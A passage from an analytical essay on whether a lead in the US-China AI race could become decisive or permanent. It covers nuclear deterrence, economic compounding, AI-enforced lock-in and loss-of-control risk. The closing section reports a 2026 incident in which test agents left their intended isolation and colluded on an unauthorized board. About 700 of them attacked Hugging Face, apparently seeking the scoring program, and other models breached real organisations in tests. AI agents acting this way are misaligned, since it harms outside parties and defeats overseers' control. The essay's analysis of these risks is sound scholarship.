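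A cyberattack on command systems might be quicker than finding every submarine. But militaries already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks, and they could isolate them further and use codes printed on paper. An attacker who got in might prevent a launch for only a few hours or days, and would have to destroy the other side's weapons or overthrow its government in that time. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered much the same possibilities in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and also doubted that AI would end mutual deterrence.

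Fearon admits he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also assumes the defender has arranged its forces well and has time to improve them, which may be the weakest part of his case. Russia has a large and varied arsenal that would be very hard to destroy. China's arsenal is smaller and its missile submarines are noisier than American ones, so China would have to do more to protect its forces.

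Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on how long the leader takes to deploy a new capability and how long its rival takes to counter it. If the leading country needs six years to spread new sensors across the Pacific, and its rival notices the project and needs four years to move its warheads somewhere safe, the rival would never be exposed, however far behind it was in AI. If the sensors take one year and the countermeasures still take four, the rival would be vulnerable for three years. Many countermeasures use old technology, which helps the weaker side, but a country can't prepare for a new weapon it doesn't know about.

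Fearon's arguments make a safe disarming attack look very unlikely, though not impossible. Aschenbrenner expects a much easier victory over a nuclear rival, one without significant casualties. Nobody has shown that a lead of two or three years would produce such a victory, let alone a lead of seven months.

A smaller lead could still matter a great deal. Fearon thinks China might be able to use AI to target American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If China got this ability first, it could seize territory that the United States would not start a nuclear war to defend. Democracies therefore have good reason not to fall behind, even if neither side could ever dictate terms to the other.

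### A rival's reason to act early

Even if a disarming attack would never work, a government might believe its enemy was about to make one possible. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for peace than the AI's actual abilities. A country that expected to become helpless might attack the leading country's datacentres first, or use sabotage and cyberattacks, which are harder to trace. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed a chapter, warns that such a country's leaders might feel they had to strike before it was too late.

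The pace of AI progress affects this choice. Pruet and colleagues point out that if AI improves gradually, the weaker country loses more by starting a war than by remaining behind. If a leader could suddenly become dominant, waiting might look worse than fighting. Suppose the weaker country thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will soon be able to dictate terms, and expects this to be five times as bad as the war it would start by attacking now. If an attack would certainly stop the rival, the expected harm from waiting is 1.5 times the harm from attacking. At a 10 percent chance, it is only half the harm from attacking.

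This is a problem for the claim that a few months could be decisive, because the more convincingly the leading country's officials make that claim, the more reason they give China to act before those months are over. To keep its lead, the country would have to hide its progress or protect its datacentres well enough to survive an attack. Sarah Kreps, the first author of the RAND collection, thinks secrecy is also dangerous, because governments that can't tell how far ahead a rival is may assume the worst.

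A country that falls behind has choices other than war. Mueller notes that China might be content to follow closely and exploit what American companies discover, much as it has done so far. That would be sensible for a government that expected to catch up within a year, but much less attractive to one that believed Aschenbrenner and thought it might never catch up.

### From ideas to weapons

Much of this depends on how quickly a country could turn its AI's ideas into weapons. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to be held back by slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits, but he still thought it could do 50 to 100 years of biological research in five to ten years, again about ten years' progress a year.

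At that pace, a country three years behind would have weapons about 30 years out of date. That would be a serious disadvantage, similar to Iraq's in 1991, but far smaller than the one Amodei described in 2026. The Middle Ages ended more than four centuries before the Second World War, so opening a gap like that in three years would require about 150 years of military progress every year. Military technology changed slowly for much of that period, so it may be fairer to count only from 1800, but that would still require nearly 50 years of progress a year. Amodei may have meant the comparison loosely, but if not, he needs to explain why weapons would advance several times faster than he expects biology to.

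Military research may face fewer delays than medical research, because researchers who test a drone don't need to recruit patients or wait years to learn whether it is safe, and governments can waive many of their own rules in an emergency. But factories also have to produce weapons in large numbers. The first F-35 squadron was ready for combat in 2015, 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the fighter, and better designers would have saved only some of that time.

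Armed forces then have to learn to use what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared the forces to someone who cannot eat a feast because their jaw is wired shut. Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, thinks governments would also have to settle thousands of small decisions among people with conflicting interests, which even a superintelligence could not do by calculation alone. He suggests that the country that uses AI best to improve its arms industry might gain the most militarily, even if another country has the best model. China already makes most of the world's small drones and builds more than half of the world's ships by tonnage.

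Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would remove many of these delays. But if people needed three years to build the first ones and China was seven months behind, China could open its own before the United States had gained much from them.

A lead of months could matter soonest in hacking, because a model can attack computers without anything having to be manufactured first. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. A country with such a model could badly damage another's power grid, banks or military communications before the other country had a comparable model. But the victim could repair the damage within weeks or months, and would still have its nuclear weapons in the meantime.

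## Whether a temporary advantage could become a permanent one

Damage that a country can repair within months does not determine the long-term future. Even if a coalition of democracies became strong enough to dictate terms to China, it would have to make that strength last, or use it to obtain something lasting before others caught up.

The coalition's lead might compound, which assumes that growth keeps accelerating or that the coalition can stop others from copying it. The coalition might instead reach a settlement while it was ahead, but both sides would have to keep their word after the balance of power changed. Its rivals might become democracies, so that it no longer mattered who was ahead, but something would have to cause that change. Or AI systems might enforce a fixed set of rules, which assumes that people can build machines that pursue the same goals indefinitely and that nobody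 can overpower.

### A lead that grows by itself

Amodei introduces his "runaway advantage" in *The Adolescence of Technology* to answer people who think countries threatened by an autocracy could find countermeasures, such as fighting its drones with their own and improving their cyberdefences as its attacks improved. He replies that only a country with comparably powerful AI could keep up. A country that was behind might never get such AI if the leader's models kept helping to build better ones. In January 2026, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

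Whether a head start grows depends on how the growth rate changes over time. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one is a year behind. The leader is always ahead by one year's growth. If both grow at 3 percent a year, the leader is 3 percent larger now and will still be 3 percent larger in a century. The gap in dollars widens, but the ratio matters more for relative power. The last column below uses a lead of seven months, the average time by which Chinese models have trailed American ones.

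| How fast both economies grow | Leader's size compared with a follower one year behind | Leader's size compared with a follower seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 30 percent a year | 1.3 times | 1.17 times |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 times | 128 times |

The ratio rises if growth accelerates, because a seven-month lead then represents more progress, or if something holds the follower back. It shrinks when growth slows. A country seven months ahead might be 128 times richer than its rival during a burst of monthly doublings. But if the rival went through the same burst seven months later, the leader would be only 2 percent richer once both had settled back to growing 3 percent a year. So acceleration alone gives the leader a large but temporary advantage, unless the leader uses it to stop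 the rival from following.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks growth could keep accelerating for a long time. At present a rich country can't quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do every job, it can spend its output on more of them, and they will produce more output, which pays for still more. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he represents this with the equation

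Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of a country's economy at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Take k = 0.01 and economies of sizes 2 and 1, which begin by growing at 2 percent and 1 percent a year. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. At 50 years its output becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing reality some time before that.

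Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He also thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce nearly everything. Amodei suggests AI might bring sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, and even at 20 percent an economy takes almost four years to double. If Amodei's forecast is right, the coalition could become very rich without outgrowing everyone else.

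Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If larger economies grow faster, the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another and growing as a single larger economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

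The leader would also have to give up some of its own growth if it stopped trading, because no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce the work of companies such as ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept that, since an economy growing fast enough would soon make up the loss.

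Britain's example is less encouraging over a longer period. Parliament banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the machine designs, sailed to America in 1789, and soon had machines running in Rhode Island. By 1913 American factories were producing more than twice as much as British ones.

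### Copying

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that followers can copy the leader instead of discovering everything themselves. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation to answer, and he thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers abroad who buy a company's robots could also take them apart to learn how to copy them.

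AI companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI is most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. German workers might use an American model to learn how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

To prevent this, Washington would have to block some of American companies' most profitable sales and treat Germany much as it treats China. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this unless a small group had seized power there. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend the chip controls and try to outgrow only authoritarian countries. Even then, he is unsure whether they could block enough copying to succeed.

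A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, argues that copying would be too slow to matter. The commenter worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast intelligence explosion. People learn from foreign products at human speed. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal and engineers elsewhere need a year to copy a new machine, their copy will be behind by the equivalent of a century of normal progress when they finish. Spying would also become harder, because a laboratory staffed by AI has no human employees for a spy to recruit.

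Davidson answers that the engineers elsewhere would have AI as well. But he concedes that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and copying might then be too slow. He still expects followers to catch up in AI once software progress slows. The outcome would then depend on how many robots and factories the leader had built by that point.

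Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's productive equipment and has six months, during which nobody else's equipment grows. If it can double its own every three months, it finishes with more than everyone else combined. If doubling takes a year, which is roughly what Davidson expected soon after AGI, it finishes with about 32 percent of the world's total. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible after an explosion in software. Nobody has good evidence about how long doubling would take, and the case for compounding depends heavily on it.

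In a note to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that denying China chips could slow it by no more than "a few years", because it will eventually make its own. Democracies would have to make their lead permanent within that time by using AI to build better AI. But he also wants them to use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

Space might give a leader another way to make its advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could claim a similar share of the solar system's resources. When technology reached its limits, other countries would catch up in knowledge, but the leader would still own nearly everything. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, though a country that powerful could ignore it. Davidson deliberately leaves military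 responses out of his analysis, but a nuclear-armed rival might well attack before the leader could claim almost everything.

### A world with one power

After the Soviet Union collapsed, international relations scholars debated how long American dominance would last. Kenneth Waltz thought it would be brief, because countries fear a dominant power even when it behaves well, and they eventually build up their strength against it. William Wohlforth replied in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead that no country could realistically try to match it. He was right that no great alliance would soon form against it. But even without an alliance, China's economy grew from about a ninth of the size of America's in 1999 to about three quarters in 2021.

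A coalition that dominated the world would also have to stay together. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each have an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. A country such as Japan or France might reasonably worry about being left behind in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared belief in democracy could hold a coalition together, or that its members could use AI to make promises they couldn't break. A single dominant country wouldn't have this problem, because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away, but that would do little to reassure allies it no longer needed.

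### A settlement obtained from strength

If superiority is likely to fade, the leader could use it to obtain a settlement. In Situational Awareness, for example, Aschenbrenner proposes offering China noninterference and shared benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option, and he hopes the offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

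Aschenbrenner's deal has what political scientists call a *commitment problem*. James Fearon described it in a 1995 article on why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Two countries may both prefer a deal today, but if one of them will be much stronger later, it can't convincingly promise not to demand better terms then. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China can't punish a dominant United States for breaking its promise of noninterference, and if China recovers, the United States may be unable to stop it from abandoning the limits.

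Ukraine was in the weaker position in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Twenty years later, Russia seized Crimea. Japan was in the recovering position between the world wars. In 1922 it agreed to keep its battleship fleet to three fifths the size of the American or British one. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor. Aschenbrenner cites the same treaty as a warning against arms control during rapid technological change. But technology would still be changing rapidly after an American victory, so the warning also applies to the deal he proposes.

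The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 until August 1949. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

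The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, and it wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out the controls. The United States would then have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Neither government would trust the other during the interval. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the American plan that December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

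The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, the year Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, thought the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. American leaders never made that threat. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

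Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that a few dozen bombs gave the United States far less power than superintelligence would, and that bombs, unlike AI, don't help to build their successors. Superintelligent spies might also have found out how close the Soviet Union was to having its own bomb. But American leaders also had little wish to start a war with a recent ally to keep their advantage, and better technology wouldn't necessarily have changed that. A democracy that led in AI might be just as reluctant to use its lead while it lasted.

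Aschenbrenner's own precedent is the later effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He describes it as a deal, backed by American military power, that offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. This effort has worked much better than the Baruch Plan. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nearly every country has joined it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, four of them outside the treaty.

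The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement about a dangerous technology can last more than half a century, but no winner imposed it on a defeated rival. The Soviet Union helped write it two decades after the American monopoly ended, and it let both superpowers keep their weapons. Many other members had their own reasons to join, since their neighbours were also agreeing not to build the bomb. An equivalent for AI would let the United States and China both keep superintelligence and work together to keep it from everyone else. That might be a good outcome, but the two countries could agree to it without either having won the race.

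### Whether rivals would become democracies

If China became a democracy, the coalition would have much less reason to defend its lead. Amodei hopes that prosperity, and information that governments can't block, would push autocracies toward democracy. Rich countries, except those that depend on oil, are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. In *Catch Up*, the economist Henry Rowen thought the connection was causal and expected democracy to spread widely as more of the world grew rich. In 1996 he had forecast that China would become a democracy around 2015. By then China's output per person, measured in dollars, had grown about elevenfold, but Xi Jinping was tightening the Communist Party's control.

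Rowen had good examples in South Korea and Taiwan, which both became democracies after decades of rapid growth. But broader comparisons suggest that wealth does more to preserve democracy than to create it. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. They found little sign, however, that dictatorships became democratic because they grew rich. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes disputed this second finding in 2003, using data that went back to the nineteenth century. In 2008 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries with their own pasts instead of with one another, and found that those whose incomes had grown faster had not, on the whole, become more democratic.

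This is more encouraging for the coalition's own members than for its hopes about China. AI could also weaken any link between growth and democracy. Growth may favour democracy partly because rulers come to depend on educated workers, who can strike or demand a say in return for their taxes. A government whose robots did most of the work would depend less on its people, somewhat like the government of an oil state.

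Access to uncensored information has a mixed record as well. In 2015, Yuyu Chen and David Yang began an experiment giving university students in Beijing free software to bypass censorship. Nearly half never activated it, and the others spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Another group also took quizzes that rewarded them for reading such news, and these students kept reading it after the quizzes stopped and became more critical of the government.

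Most East Germans could watch West German television without special software. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that watching it made them more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. An AI that talks with people might be better than television at interesting them in politics, but their government could also give them a persuasive AI of its own.

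The clearest successes are West Germany and Japan, which American-led occupations helped turn into lasting democracies after 1945. But both had surrendered after total defeat, and none of the advocates proposes occupying China. A conversion can also fail to last. Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s and is a dictatorship again.

### Rules that AI enforces

AI might keep a political settlement in force after whoever imposed it had lost power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that people with AGI could build institutions that pursued almost any goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The goal could be to make decisions democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons or honour a particular religion. The paper says such an institution would have to preserve a record of its purpose, keep its machines working towards it and defeat anyone who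 tried to stop it.

The first part is the easiest. An AI trained to understand the aims behind a constitution could answer questions that its drafters never thought of, which the written text can't do, and could continue long after they were dead. Engineers can protect the stored AI from errors by keeping several copies and using the value of each digit that appears in most of them. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Storing copies far apart would also allow some to survive any local disaster.

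Keeping the AIs loyal is harder, because they would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. For an important decision, the institution could ask a fresh copy of the original AI to judge. It could also brief several copies in different ways, then have them debate the question and vote on it. It could regularly reset most of its AI systems. If an argument still seemed likely to change their goals, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it, and in the extreme case it could halt progress in philosophy or technology.

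An institution with loyal AIs wouldn't have to fear mutiny, but it might still have to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, and expected it to fall a long way. At a low enough price, an institution could assign an AI to watch each person. They think less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

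Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could also do without human heirs, since its machines wouldn't age. But an institution that only removed the problem of succession would gain little, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

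The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country that trains an AI to understand a constitution and then gives the AI the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the AI. When a dispute arose, the country could restart the original AI and consult it, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.

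Two countries could do something similar with a treaty. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. Neither government could then break its promise by force, because its own machines would refuse to help. This would address the commitment problem in Aschenbrenner's offer. But nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its internal workings reliably enough, and each side would have to be sure the other had no hidden robots. China would also have to let Americans examine the AI that ran its army when it had most reason to fear them.

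The leader does not need all these tools when it first gets ahead. MacAskill suggests that a government which could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Seventeen such steps would cover more than a million years. A government's chance of completing all seventeen would be 42 percent if its chance of completing each step were 95 percent, and 84 percent if it were 99 percent.

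The best answer to the objection that leads are temporary is that even a lead that ended when China could make its own chips might be long enough, if the leader could first build machines that enforced its rules. Finnveden and colleagues think it might take additional time after AGI to develop AI that is stable enough for this, and they don't promise that the leader could do it before the lead ended.

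Their institution also begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have that dominance if most of the world's powers agreed to create it, but a country that merely had the best AI would not. They explain how a dominant power could stay dominant, but not how a country with a lead would become dominant. MacAskill expects capabilities to grow so fast that even a small lead could soon become decisive. This is the compounding argument again, and the same doubts about copying and factories apply to it.

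Several such institutions might exist at once. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asks what would happen if these institutions' values conflicted. The paper suggests that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each power could keep what it had indefinitely. Both the coalition's members and the dictatorships might then remain safe from conquest forever.

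The economist Robin Hanson doubts that even a single dominant power could last for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he expects it to face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens. This matters if "for ever" is meant literally, but it would hardly change what anyone should do about AI now.

A more practical objection is that people may not want such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that it is feasible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that can't be changed later. Voters in a democracy may be especially reluctant because they are used to reversing their decisions.

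Such an institution also requires AI systems that reliably keep the goals people give them. Finnveden and colleagues think researchers could probably learn to build these with enough time and effort, but acknowledge that nobody knows how yet. They warn that if developers keep making AI more capable and more numerous without solving this problem, humanity could permanently lose power to AI systems.

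## Whether a country that races stays in control of its AI

Humanity could also lose power to AI much earlier, while countries are still racing to build it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the race would probably end this way. He attacked Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month Amodei proposed it.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a *suicide race*, which both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds AGI, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks both would lose because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His argument requires only that AGI arrive before a reliable way to control it, regardless of when that happens.

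Tegmark has several reasons to expect that order. Engineers built thinking machines without understanding the brain, just as they built flying machines without first building a mechanical bird. Most research on *alignment*, which aims to give AI the goals its developers intend, has gone into training language models not to say harmful things. Tegmark compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which doesn't change them. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

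Racing would leave less time to solve these problems. Tegmark thinks that if the West adopts the entente strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejects the argument that a company with a plan must hide it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control.

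Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe AI could take over, and only predict that they will stay in control. He expects an eternal 1984 with a non-human Big Brother instead of the "eternal 1991" Amodei hopes for. He wants countries to build only AI they can control until somebody solves the control problem. A month later, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he made the same objection to the congressional commission's proposal for a national AGI programme.

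Tegmark was more confident than his evidence justified. One commenter thought only two of the examples of deceptive AI he cited supported his claim. In some of the others, the developers hadn't tried to prevent deception.

A government might also race without being suicidal if it expected to test AGI in a sealed laboratory. It could then find out how dangerous the technology was before its rivals built it, but only if the laboratory stayed sealed.

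### Two payoff tables

Invented numbers make the difference between the two races easier to see. Suppose a country scores 100 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, 80 if both countries hold back, 40 if its rival wins, and 0 if anyone loses control. Each cell lists the American score first.

| Arms race | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 80, 80 | 40, 100 |
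| United States races | 100, 40 | 70, 70 |

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each scores 70 on average. The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both therefore race, although each would score 80 if neither did.

In Tegmark's version, anyone who finishes the race loses control.

| Suicide race | China holds back | China races |
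|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 80, 80 | 0, 0 |
| United States races | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Racing now gains nothing, and it throws away the 80 that the United States might have had if China held back.

Most people think losing control is possible but not certain. If China holds back and the United States races alone with a chance *p* of losing control, the United States scores 100(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than 80, its score if both hold back, only if *p* is below 20 percent. At any higher risk, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too.

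If China races anyway, American restraint doesn't remove the danger, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Americans too. Suppose a Chinese project racing alone has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and that the chance of a loss of control rises if the United States joins and both have to hurry. How much extra risk the United States should accept depends on how bad it would be for China to win.

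| American score if China wins | Highest risk of losing control at which the United States should still join the race |
|---|---|
| 70 (bad, but later generations could recover) | 34 percent |
| 40 | 54 percent |
| 10 (almost as bad as losing control) | 85 percent |

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny can therefore consistently accept a frightening risk of catastrophe. The commenter who questioned Tegmark's evidence thought the dispute was mainly about how these two risks compare. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is 50 to 75 percent likely if nobody acts to prevent it. Tegmark could hate dictatorship just as much and still refuse to race, because he thinks loss of control is far more likely.

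The tables treat the chance of losing control as fixed. Amodei (2026) objects to that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and govern AI, so building it isn't like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. That seems right, but a company or country in a close race may not feel free to be careful.

### How close races become dangerous

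Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and the winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. But care slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins.

The teams in the model also differ in *enmity*, meaning how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

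Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a level of care *s*, the team behind it can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity. Overtaking is more attractive whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the most care the leader can safely take is

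s = Δ / e,

and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. If the lead is larger than *e*, the leader can take every precaution and the chance falls to zero.

To put this in months, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a project by a year.

| Leader's head start | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92 percent | 83 percent |
| 3 months | 75 percent | 50 percent |
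| 7 months | 42 percent | 0 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

If every precaution took two years instead, a seven-month lead at full enmity would leave a 71 percent chance of disaster. These figures aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that full care makes AI perfectly safe, which Tegmark would deny, and that no care makes disaster certain, which most developers would deny.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. Going from two teams to five then shrinks the average gap between the best two from a third to a sixth, and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 percent to 83 percent.

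The teams can be safer when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster in the same example is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little by skimping on safety, but if every team knows the gap is tiny, skimping may decide the race. This is a problem for proposals that governments be open about their AI so that rivals don't assume the worst. Such openness may make war less likely but still encourage a close follower to take risks.

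Enmity in the model, much like the last payoff table, measures how bad it would be for one side if the other won. If Americans believe a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny, their enmity is close to 1, and a Chinese government that expected permanent subordination would feel much the same. The belief that losing would mean permanent tyranny gives democracies their strongest reason to win, but it also makes both sides less careful.

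The gap between American laboratories may matter more than the gap between countries. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The best Chinese models have usually been further behind. If he is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may feel more pressure from one another than from China, and a larger American lead wouldn't relieve that pressure. Aschenbrenner's proposed merger of the laboratories would help, as would rules that slowed all of them equally.

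### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their own survival first. If both are true, the paper argues, racing increases the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

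War is the most direct danger of a race, because a state that puts survival first has reason to attack before its rival becomes unbeatable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race could tip a crisis over Taiwan into war. Losing control of the AI would be disastrous because an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. If the United States kept control, Congress and the courts might be unable to check the power of the few people commanding the AI.

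Advocates cannot easily dismiss the risk of a Chinese attack by arguing that superintelligence would be less powerful. If it were too weak to threaten China's survival, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also gain less by winning the race.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control is not quite complete, though, because a decisive weapon need not be hard to control. Hydrogen bombs can destroy a country, yet no government has lost control of its arsenal. The power of superintelligence affects how bad a loss of control would be, but the likelihood of losing control depends on how well people understand the machines and how much they hurry. Katzke and Futerman therefore need something like Tegmark's claim about alignment, or the model's claim about haste, to show that the race would probably end in a loss of control.

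Katzke and Futerman describe superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. The payoff tables fit this description when the risk of losing control is high enough. For example, the original scores can be combined with a risk of 30 percent if one country races and 40 percent if both do. If China holds back, the United States then scores 80 by holding back and 70 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 28 by holding back and 42 by racing. The United States should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 58 percent chance that China will. If the risks are 50 and 60 percent, that threshold falls to 21 percent.

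An advocate of racing could agree that this is a trust dilemma and still favor racing, arguing that nobody should trust the Chinese Communist Party enough to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable. Their argument shows that the case for racing rests partly on distrust, and that any way for each side to check on the other would weaken that case.

### The Hugging Face breach

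In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and had nothing to do with the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, described what happened in its August 2026 "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

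The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's "Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

Amodei wrote that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He warned against treating the breach as one company's failure. His own company, Anthropic, had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026).

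This is better evidence for Tegmark's argument than anything he had in 2024. The agents came from a leading laboratory, which tried and failed to keep them apart. That failure should worry anyone who hopes to test AGI safely in a sealed laboratory.

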